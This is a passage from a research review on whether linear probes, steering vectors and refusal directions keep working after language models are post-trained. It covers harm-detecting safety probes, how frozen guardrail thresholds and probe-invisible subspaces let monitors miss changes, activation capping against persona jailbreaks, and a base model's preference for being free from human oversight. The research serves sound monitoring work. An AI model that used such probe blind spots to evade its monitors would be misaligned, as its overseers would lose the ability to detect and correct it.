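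The replies changed accordingly. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model replied that it was flattered, while the post-trained model replied that the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The base model already answered some of these prompts as an AI assistant made by Anthropic, so the comparison is between two versions of the same character.

Across the emotions, the base model's readings correlated with the post-trained model's at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on charged ones. The change on neutral prompts correlated with the change on charged prompts at 0.90. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that post-training applied much the same transformation regardless of context. This is consistent with training adding one fixed vector to the activation at the colon, which would shift each emotion's reading by a similar amount on any prompt. That vector could represent the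 Assistant's more measured manner, as they believe, or partly something unrelated to emotion that happens to overlap with these directions.

The 171 readings are also far from independent. Two components, roughly pleasantness and intensity, account for 41% of the variance among the vectors. The correlations could therefore stay high even if post-training had preserved those broad dimensions but disrupted finer distinctions, such as between guilt and shame.

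Sofroniew and colleagues say that they did not try to measure whether the directions had changed. They assumed that the vectors kept their meaning, citing the stability of representations that Anthropic had reported in the model's system card, its published safety report. If post-training rotated a direction, a vector taken from one model could show a change in the emotion's level where none had occurred. Suppose the base model encodes brooding along (0.6, 0.8) and the post-trained model encodes it along (1, 0). A reply with 5 units of brooding has the activation (3, 4) in the base model and (5, 0) in the post-trained model. Projecting these activations onto the post-trained model's vector gives 3 and 5, so brooding seems to have increased although both models represent the same amount.

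A rotation of this kind shrinks the base model's readings towards zero, and they are less spread out than the post-trained model's, which run from −0.044 to 0.050. But shrinkage can't explain why "happy" went from positive to negative or "brooding" from negative to positive, so some of the change in level is probably real, though the size of any single change is uncertain.

The best evidence that the directions survived is a steering experiment in the study's appendix. The researchers repeated the activity-preference test on the base model, using the post-trained model's vectors. The emotions whose readings best predicted the base model's preferences also shifted those preferences most under steering, with a correlation of 0.87, against 0.85 in the post-trained model, so the vectors influence preferences in both models. However, this tests transfer from the later model to the earlier one,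 and without vectors fitted on the base model, there is no measure of how well steering could work there.

In the same experiment, post-training reversed a preference between two activities but barely changed the "hostile" and "blissful" readings on one of them, being free from human oversight. The base model preferred this activity (Elo 1619) to answering simple factual questions (1407), while the post-trained model strongly preferred the questions (1727 against 620). The "hostile" reading on the oversight activity went from 0.012 to 0.011, and the "blissful" reading fell by 0.006, no more than it did for converting units.

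Anthropic summarises the study by saying that the emotion vectors are inherited from pretraining and that post-training shapes how they activate. The study measured the effect of post-training on activation, but the claim that the vectors are inherited depends on the steering result and the assumption.

### The assistant axis in instruction-tuned and base models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) refitted directions on a base model, which the emotion study did not do. They began with three instruction-tuned (post-trained) models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 characters, such as an editor or a ghost, and answered 240 questions under five prompts per character. A second model judged how fully each answer stayed in character. For each character that a model played well enough, the researchers averaged the activations over the response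 tokens at a middle layer to get a role vector.

The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first component had bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. When the models answered as themselves, their activations lay almost at the edge of the consultant end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the mean activation of those answers minus the mean of the role vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

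Gemma 2 27B has a public base version, so Lu and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned model's answers through the base model and repeated the analysis there. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the instruction-tuned model, or angles of about 22, 30 and 34 degrees. Some of this difference may be estimation noise, which a second fit on the same model would measure. The ordinary Assistant answers again fell at one end of the first component. This shows that the base model already distinguished Assistant-like text from role-play, but not that it would write like the Assistant by default, since it was reading another model's text.

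They also report a cosine above 0.99 between the two models' vectors for every role. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because they define a role vector as a mean activation rather than a difference between two means, so all roles share a large common part. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 although they differ from their average in opposite directions. The components are a fairer comparison because the researchers computed them after subtracting the mean across roles.

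In the second experiment, the researchers extracted the axis from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the matching base models. Each base model continued an opening such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as" 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant end made the speakers in these continuations more likely to be therapists, consultants or coaches and less likely to have a spiritual or religious purpose. They also described themselves as friendlier and more helpful.

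In the instruction-tuned models, the Assistant end of the axis is associated with being an AI. When asked to act as a lawyer or a debugger, these models often still identified as language models. Steering them away from the Assistant end made them drop that identity, and Qwen in particular then invented human names, birthplaces and years of experience. In base models, by contrast, steering towards the Assistant end produces a helpful human. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in pretraining and picks up further associations, such as being an AI, afterwards.

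This result is more worrying for a pointer to humans than the cosines suggest. If someone had found this direction in the base model and labelled it "helpful human professional", it would have moved little during post-training, but its best example would now be the AI itself. The evidence is indirect, because nobody fitted such a probe on the base model first and the two kinds of model were given different prompts. An opening like "My job is to" also tends to elicit a human speaker, since people wrote most of the text that begins that way. The direction may have represented a "helpful professional voice" all along, with the Assistant as a new example of it.

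### Level, direction and meaning

Post-training can change how active a direction usually is, the direction itself, or what it represents. Each comparison in these studies is sensitive to a different one of these changes.

| Comparison | Usual level | Direction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same emotion vectors read on both versions of Claude | Yes, if the directions stayed put | No | No |
| Those vectors used to steer the base version | No | Only a large change | Only through preferences |
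| Character components refitted on base Gemma | No | Yes | No |
| Assistant axis used to steer base Gemma and Llama | No | Only a large change | Roughly |

As with the probe for children's messages earlier, a change of level is enough to break a handle that uses a fixed threshold. Lu and colleagues propose one, called activation capping, to keep a model in its Assistant character. With v the assistant axis and τ a threshold, they replace the activation h at several layers by

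h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0).

The cap raises the projection v·h to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Setting τ at the 25th percentile of projections in the study's own data cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that assign the model a malicious character) by nearly 60% without hurting the model's scores on four capability tests. If τ were 10 and further training shifted the projections of ordinary answers from about 12 to 8, the cap would alter nearly all of those answers, even if the axis had not moved.

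Here too, only the threshold needs replacing. A rotated direction has to be refitted on fresh contrasting examples. For emotions, the examples already exist, and running the same stories through the base model would give 171 vectors to compare with those from the post-trained model. A change of meaning is harder to detect, because a refitted direction could closely match the old one, as Gemma's first component did, even though what it best describes has changed from a human consultant to an AI.

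## A probe for harmful requests carried from four base models to their successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether a linear probe trained on a base model can still detect harmful requests, a category that depends on human judgement, after further training. Tsatsos applied the probe, unchanged, to two models that developers had trained further from that base, and compared it with a probe refitted on each of them. The studies of personas and emotions, by contrast, mostly steered with an old direction or measured how active it was.

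Tsatsos did this for four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The two successors of each are the chat model that its developer released after instruction tuning and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, using 800,000 samples curated with its stronger model R1. He left out checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone because they had barely changed from their bases.

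### Prompts that share their alarming words

Harmful requests usually contain different words from harmless ones, so a probe can score well on most datasets by detecting vocabulary. XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts, makes this harder because its 250 safe prompts contain alarming words that its 200 unsafe prompts also use. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. The labels mark which prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse.

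The safe prompts come in ten types, such as homonyms and historical events, and the unsafe ones in eight contrasting types. Tsatsos combined these types into eight groups, each containing one or two safe types and their unsafe contrast. He trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each group, so he always tested the probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

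He also chose the layer without using the test group. For every layer, he fitted a difference-of-means direction on six of the seven training groups and scored it on the seventh. He repeated this with each group held out in turn and took the layer with the best average score. The chosen layer could differ between test groups, and for Llama it ranged from 12 to 23. As a check, he repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per base model.

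The activations are averages over the last eight tokens of each prompt. Tsatsos gave every model the raw text with no chat formatting, so a base model and its successors processed the same tokens and can be compared directly. However, this tests the chat models outside the format in which people use them.

For an independent test, he trained each probe on all of XSTest and applied it to 2,474 prompts from other sources. Of these, 1,974 come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. The benchmark's moderation judged 655 of them toxic and the other 1,319 safe, though the safe ones sound harmful. The remaining 500 prompts are ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The OR-Bench AUCs below compare the toxic prompts with the safe ones that sound harmful. Telling toxic prompts from Alpaca instructions is much easier, and every probe did so with an AUC of at least 0.94.

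### Small changes in AUC, large rotations

The table shows AUCs on XSTest, averaged over the eight test groups. Rotation is the angle between the difference-of-means directions of the base model and its successor. The last column shows how much the base probe's AUC on OR-Bench changed when Tsatsos applied the probe to the successor.

| Successor | Base probe on base | Base probe on successor | Refitted probe | Rotation | Change on OR-Bench |
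|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° | +0.024 |
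| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° | +0.011 |

The transferred probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. With one fixed layer per base model, the largest loss on XSTest was 0.019. The angle predicted these changes poorly. In all four distilled models the direction rotated by more than 30 degrees, yet the AUC on XSTest fell by at most 0.011 and rose slightly in two of them.

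These results don't show that the probes work equally well on both versions of a model. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the confidence interval on XSTest includes a loss of 0.045. The XSTest intervals are also too narrow because they treat the eight test results as independent, even though any two of the eight probes share six of their seven training groups. OR-Bench doesn't have this problem, and the transferred probe had a small but statistically significant loss there on the distilled Qwen2.5-32B. Agreement across four base models and two prompt sets is better evidence than any one interval. But this is one researcher's work, all the base models come from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and all the distilled models come from one recipe.

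In all eight cases, a probe refitted on the successor separated the prompts better than the original probe did on the base model. Comparing the transferred probe only with the base model's AUC therefore overstates its stability, because the prompts are easier to separate on the successors.

Other studies disagree about whether post-training generally makes such concepts easier to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that OLMo-3's post-training lowered the error of truth probes at every number of training labels. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that toxic content was about 20% harder to classify in instruction-tuned models than in their base models. It also warns that safety classifiers collapse when a model's representations drift, but it simulated the drift instead of using real successors.

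### Whether the harm direction moved more than others

A rotation of 35 degrees is hard to interpret without knowing how far other directions moved. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way as the safety direction, but from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of them came from dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three came from whether the prompt opened with "How", whether it had a capitalised word later on, and whether it was longer than the median.

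In three of the four distilled models, the safety direction rotated slightly more than every one of the 35 group directions, and in the fourth it rotated less than any of them. The gaps were only about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in all four. So distillation seems to have rotated the whole space by roughly this much, rather than affecting the safety direction in particular. Sampling noise doesn't explain the rotation, since correcting for it changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

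The cosine between two directions also depends on how the activations are scaled. A few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values, and they dominate the cosine when it is computed on raw activations. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine between the base and distilled directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which group Tsatsos held out. He therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation in each coordinate before measuring the angle. Cosines from studies that scale activations differently aren't directly comparable with his.

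### Why a probe can survive rotation

Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread σ, and their means are d′σ apart. The number d′ measures how well the probe separates the classes. The difference between the scores of a random unsafe prompt and a random safe one is also Gaussian, with mean d′σ and spread σ√2, because the variances of independent draws add. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

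AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Turning this around gives d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC), which converts any AUC into a separation.

Suppose each class forms a cloud in activation space with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the line between the two centres turns by an angle θ during training. The old probe still measures along the old line, where the distance between the centres is d′σ · cos θ. The standard deviation along that line is still σ, so the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation that a refitted probe would find.

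For the distilled Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation goes as follows.

| Quantity | Transferred probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Φ⁻¹(AUC) | 1.265 | 1.476 |
| d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) | 1.79 | 2.09 |

The transferred probe keeps 1.79/2.09, or about 0.86, of the separation, while cos 35.1° is 0.82. Tsatsos reports 0.88 because he computed the share for each test group and then averaged. Averaging last gives a slightly different result because d′ is a nonlinear function of AUC.

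The same formula shows that AUC falls slowly as a probe rotates. If the probe had kept exactly 0.82 of the separation, its AUC would have been 0.886, only 0.044 below the refitted probe's. A 60-degree rotation would leave an AUC of 0.77. At a cosine of 0.3, which is the similarity between OLMo-3's earliest and latest persona vectors, it would be about 0.67. It is therefore unremarkable for a probe to keep most of its AUC after a 35-degree rotation, provided the clouds are roughly round.

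On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation, in the order of the table. This is 6 to 16 percentage points more than expected from the cosines. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is perpendicular to the probe's weights w. Moving an activation h perpendicular to w does not change the score w·h + b.

To illustrate this explanation in two dimensions, suppose the probe uses only the first coordinate, the average safe prompt is at (0, 0), and the average unsafe prompt is at (2, 0). Further training moves the unsafe average to (2, 1.4), which turns the line between the averages by 35 degrees. The probe's scores don't change. But if both classes have a spread of 1 in every direction, a refitted probe can also use the second coordinate and reach a separation of √(2² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.44. The old probe's separation is still 2, which is 2/2.44 ≈ 0.82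 of the refitted probe's, or cos 35°.

The share of the refitted probe's separation that the old probe keeps can exceed the cosine only if the refitted probe gains little from the movement. If the prompts have a spread of 3 along the second coordinate, the refitted separation is only √(2² + (1.4/3)²) ≈ 2.05, and the old probe keeps 97% of it. So the result on the distilled models is consistent with a rotation into directions along which prompts already vary a lot for other reasons. It is also consistent with the refitted probe missing some of the separation because it has only a few hundred training prompts and thousands of coordinates.

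The surplus is uncertain. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B's interval excludes zero, and the instruction-tuned models show no consistent surplus, with Qwen2.5-14B keeping 7 points less than its cosine predicts. The prediction also assumes that the probe points along the difference of means, which a fitted probe generally doesn't. For the distilled models, the weights of the base and refitted probes had cosines of only 0.67 to 0.77. Tsatsos didn't measure how much two probes fitted on the same model differ, so it is unknown how much of the difference between the base and refitted probes comes from training.

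Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, define a probe-invisible subspace for any set of linear probes. It contains the directions perpendicular to every probe, so movement along them changes no probe's score. For a single probe on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models support the same concepts, the parts of their activations that affect the probes' scores correspond exactly, even when the rest does not. A probe can therefore still work after a large change in a model. For the same reason, if later training adds a better distinction between harmful and harmless requests within those 4,095 dimensions, the old probe will not detect it.

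### Scores that move while the ranking holds

A filter needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. At the default threshold of zero, the base probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts.

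Choosing the threshold on XSTest didn't help. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, which generally receive lower scores.

Thresholds can also fail when the prompts stay the same and the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each harm probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the earlier model, then used the same probe and threshold on the later one. When they moved a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version, the share of benign prompts it flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUC fell by less than 0.006. Between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, the share of harmful prompts the probe detected fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUC hardly changed.

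They also tested the step from base to instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which is one of Tsatsos's pairs. The false alarm rate roughly doubled, although the AUC rose slightly. Tsatsos's finding that the probe survives this step therefore holds for ranking but not for a filter with a fixed threshold.

Shire and Kim could predict most of this change in false alarms from just the mean and standard deviation of the benign prompts' scores on the updated model. Their predictions were within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 comparisons, compared with 73% when they used only the shift in the mean. Recomputing the threshold from the updated model's scores on stored benign prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target, with no new labels.

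### Fine-tuning that does break probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, got a less encouraging result with probes trained on two instruction-tuned models. Fine-tuning the models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, lowered the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, did so in about 2%. Refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the models still represented the concepts but the old probes no longer lined up with them.

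Duan's results vary by concept, which explains some of the disagreement with Tsatsos. The most stable of Duan's four probes distinguishes XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones, as Tsatsos's probe does. It had a large drop in only 8% of cases across all updates, compared with 36% for Duan's harmfulness probe, which was trained on a different dataset. The two studies therefore agree on XSTest prompts, and Tsatsos may have picked an unusually robust case.

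The results also depend on which layer the probe reads. Duan read six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos chose layers that separated the classes well. Shire and Kim found that AUC changed by at most 0.006 at their chosen layers but fell by up to 0.106 at other layers of the same models.

The subject of the further training may matter more than either. Duan's harmfulness probe degraded mainly after fine-tuning on safety and hardly at all after fine-tuning on privacy. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on either ordinary Alpaca instructions or PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful and harmless answers. At the worst-affected layer, the false-alarm rate reached 1.6 times its target after the Alpaca training and 21 times after the safety training. At the layer they had chosen for the probe, both kinds of training moved the average activation of benign prompts almost perpendicular to the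 probe. But the safety training moved it further, both overall and along the probe, and when the overall shift is large, even a small component along the probe is enough to push many prompts over the threshold.

This makes distillation on reasoning a fairly easy test for a harm probe to pass, even though it changes the model a lot. Developers also train assistants specifically on how to handle harmful requests, and that training is the most likely to change a direction for harm.

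### Harm or the look of harm

A probe that detects alarming phrasing could survive any amount of training, because training doesn't change the words in a prompt. To test for this, Tsatsos trained text-only baselines. On XSTest, the best of them, which counts sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728. The probes scored higher in every test group, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640, and the base probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The advantage was smallest for Llama-3.1-8B, where the two confidence intervals overlap.

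The OR-Bench result partly reproduces an earlier, more negative one. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on common sets of malicious and benign prompts. Their accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sets, but between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two other sets. Simple word-count classifiers did nearly as well as the probes on the original sets.

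To see what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt but keep its structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased the same prompts to remove the typical phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Instruction tuning made little difference. In three pairs of models, accuracy on a new dataset for the instruction-tuned model was within about five points of the base model's.

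Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so they could make the distinction that the probes missed. A frozen probe that works as well on a successor as on its base model may therefore show only that both models encode the same surface cues in similar ways.

Tsatsos's OR-Bench results are weak evidence that the harm concept itself changed. On the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the refitted probes beat the transferred ones by about 0.06, compared with about 0.025 on XSTest. Both sets of probes were trained on the same 450 prompts, so the extra accuracy on unfamiliar prompts came from the later models' activations. Instruction tuning may have given these two models a representation of harm that generalises better, though the refitted probe did slightly worse than the transferred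 one on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the improvement is real, a goal tied to the base model's vector would not have benefited from it.

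## Truthfulness, refusal and cognitive-bias directions moved between model versions

A probe reads a model's activations, but a steering vector works only if the model's later layers respond to it. An old direction can therefore fail to steer a later model even if an old probe still works there, as the harm probe did after distillation. Researchers have tested whether directions for truth, refusal, cognitive biases and mathematical reasoning still steer later models. These are at best close to concepts about people. People supply the labels for truth, but refusal is something the assistant does, and a cognitive-bias direction concerns errors in the model's own answers rather than its representation of how people err.

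### Steering failures in a model that nobody has retrained

Steering often fails even without further training. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, they steered at layer 13 with the difference between the mean activations for answers that show a behaviour and for answers that don't. They then measured how far this shifted the model's preference towards the answer that shows it.

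The average shift was positive, but steering moved the preference the wrong way on about a third of the questions (3% to 50%, depending on the set). A vector that fails this often after further training may have done no better before it, so a test of transfer also needs its results on the old model.

Braun and colleagues also built vectors from the same examples in seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or worked examples. Vectors from the different formats steered about equally well on average, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. When the researchers kept the format and resampled a few hundred examples, the cosine was above 0.99. As with OLMo-3's evil vectors, changing only the format can greatly lower the cosine.

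Steering worked best where the individual difference vectors pointed in similar directions and, as Bhattarai and Alhanai also found, where the two kinds of answer were well separated. Steering should survive further training that preserves this separation, unless the later layers start using the direction differently.

Tests of cognitive-bias directions also need a comparison with random directions. *CogBias* (2026) fitted a direction for each of four families of bias in a Llama and a Qwen model. Directions orthogonal to the fitted ones lowered the bias scores about as much as the fitted ones did. A direction fitted for one family lowered the score by 0.14 on that family and by 0.13 on the others. The paper concludes that any large enough perturbation reduces the measured bias. An old vector that lowers a bias score in a later model may therefore not have kept its meaning, because a random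 vector might have done the same.

### Truth directions before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with two post-trained versions, one trained with SFT only and the developer's finished Instruct model. They worked mainly with the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. The truth data were six sets of short, unambiguous statements, such as "The otter is a mammal", about cities, Spanish vocabulary, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and general facts.

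Du and colleagues define the truth direction t as the difference between a layer's mean activations on true statements and on false ones. The directions from the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama had high cosine similarity with one another. Du and colleagues also used t as a probe, fitting it on five datasets and testing it on the sixth.

To steer, they asked the model whether a statement was true and added t or subtracted it. Let P be the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the intervention effect is

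(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

the fraction of the distance to always answering "TRUE" that steering covers. If P rises from −0.8 to 0.82, the effect is 1.62/1.8 = 0.9. For true statements, the calculation is the same with "FALSE" as the target. The table gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test set | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering effect, own vector | Steering effect, base vector |
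|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's vector steered the Instruct model at least as well as the Instruct model's own vector did. Results were similar for the SFT version of Llama and for Mistral's Instruct model. The base vector's slight advantage may come from its length, because Du and colleagues added each vector without rescaling it.

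This is the clearest case of a steering vector surviving post-training, though the experimental design favoured that result. The steering prompts began with four worked examples, two true and two false, so every version of the model had the same task in the same format. By contrast, the persona vectors from OLMo-3's base model were tested in a different format from the one used to extract them. The base model also already classified the statements well. Post-training is unlikely to change what a model has learned about subjects such as otters, and nobody tested the old direction on disputed statements or on falsehoods that many people believe.

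In a related experiment, Du and colleagues copied activations from one version of a model into another while the second judged whether a statement was true. Copying from the base model into the post-trained one almost always transferred the fact, but copying the other way often failed. They infer that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones. If so, a vector from the base model, like a frozen harm probe, could keep working in the post-trained model but miss whatever training had added.

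### Refusal directions and the method of post-training

Refusal gave the opposite result. Du and colleagues fitted refusal directions to harmful and harmless requests in Llama models, with smaller experiments on Qwen and Gemma. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from both post-trained versions, and it generally failed to control refusal in them. But directions from a post-trained model did work in its base model.

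Du and colleagues' explanation is that truth directions form mostly in pretraining, whereas refusal comes largely from post-training. A base model seldom refuses anything, so the contrast between its activations on harmful and harmless requests contains little information about refusing. The low cosine similarity may also be a result of how they chose the vectors. They tried every layer and token position and kept the most effective vector, and directions from different places in a network can differ even if training has changed nothing.

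The harm probe's direction rotated by only 24 degrees between the same two versions of Llama, although it too came from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. But Tsatsos chose layers that separated the prompts well, while Du and colleagues chose a vector for its effect on refusals. Perhaps the base model already represents harm, and post-training connects that representation to a separate one for declining a request.

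Adding the base refusal direction made the SFT version of Llama refuse most harmless requests, although it had almost no effect on the Instruct version. Removing the direction from the SFT version left its refusals unchanged. The SFT model therefore still responded to the old direction but did not depend on it to refuse, as one would expect if training had built a new mechanism for refusal and left some of the old sensitivity in place.

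The training method also affects where the refusal direction moves. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that begin by reasoning about whether the request is safe, or ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and to a different place from the other methods. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning.

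Knowing that a model has learned to refuse is therefore not enough to predict its refusal direction. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the training method, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and its training used a different set of prompts. The side effects of steering also varied by model, and steering strengths that left Gemma's score on general-knowledge questions roughly unchanged reduced Llama's to zero.

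The refusal direction seems to change much less in later stages of post-training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that in the released OLMo checkpoints, a working refusal direction exists after SFT and stays closely aligned with the final model's direction through DPO and reinforcement learning. OLMo's persona and evaluation-awareness directions also moved mainly between the base model and the SFT checkpoint.

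### A cognitive-bias direction in a reasoning model

Training on long chains of reasoning may change steering differently. For *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 test items covering 11 kinds of bias, including framing effects and base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is). Each item contains a tempting wrong answer.

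The study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the distilled reasoning model that Tsatsos also used, and the Instruct version of OLMo-3 with the Think version at 7B and 32B. It also compared Qwen-3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. R1-Distill gave the biased answer on 25.5% of items, against 33.2% for Llama-Instruct, but remained highly vulnerable to base-rate neglect and to the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be likelier than one of them alone). In OLMo-3 32B, the rate fell from 19.6% for Instruct to 0.4% for Think.

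Liu and Sreedhar then steered along a linear probe's direction on the three categories where the models were vulnerable. In Llama-Instruct, the share of lures taken rose steadily from 31% at α = +5 to 69% at α = −5, and no output became incoherent. This result passes the control from *CogBias*, because a perturbation that only disrupts the model should not raise the bias when reversed.

The same kind of steering failed in R1-Distill, although the bias distinction was still linearly decodable there. Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers, including the one where a probe decoded the distinction best. Over the full range of α, the rate at which the model gave the lure answer changed by at most 5 percentage points, with no consistent trend.

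It is not known whether rescaling would help. Liu and Sreedhar used the same unit scale in both models, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues adjusted the scale of persona vectors for the typical length of each model's activations. In a further diagnostic, steering again had no effect on the final answers and barely changed the model's predictions on the prompt, so it may have been too weak. Liu and Sreedhar claim only that a fixed, unit-scale direction can fail in R1-Distill, and they do not rule out that calibrated steering or steering at many layers would work.

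R1-Distill and Llama-Instruct were trained separately from the same base model, so comparing them is not quite the same as comparing one model before and after further training. The difference between them could come from distillation or from the instruction tuning that only Llama-Instruct received.

The chain of thought is another possible explanation. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusal in this model depends on its written reasoning as well as on a direction in its activations, which makes simple steering less effective. A model that reasons for hundreds of tokens before answering has many chances to correct for constant steering. Liu and Sreedhar also found that a probe's ability to separate the cases changes during the reasoning, so a direction fitted before the reasoning starts may work only early in the reasoning.

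### Borrowed vectors for mathematics

Some vectors keep part of their effect when researchers move them between versions of a model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors with reinforcement learning instead of extracting them from contrasting examples. They added a vector, initially zero, at every layer, froze the model's own weights, and trained the vectors to make correct answers to mathematics problems more likely. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3 to 42.9, close to the 43.8 reached by training all the weights.

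Each model then received the vectors trained on a related model. A transferred gain of 1 means that these vectors helped as much as the model's own, and 0 means that they did not help. If a model scored 20 without vectors, 40 with its own and 35 with the related model's, the transferred gain would be 15/20 = 0.75.

| Family | Base vectors in Instruct | Instruct vectors in base | Base vectors in Math | Math vectors in base |
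|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | – | – |

In all three families, vectors from the base model worked better in the Instruct model than Instruct vectors did in the base model. Transfers between the Instruct and Math versions did worse, with gains from −0.34 to 0.31. In the transfer with the lowest gain, the borrowed vectors made the recipient worse at mathematics. Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and instruction tuning largely preserve the directions. That is a generous reading, since the gain averages 0.37 over all 14 transfers and exceeds 0.5 in only four.

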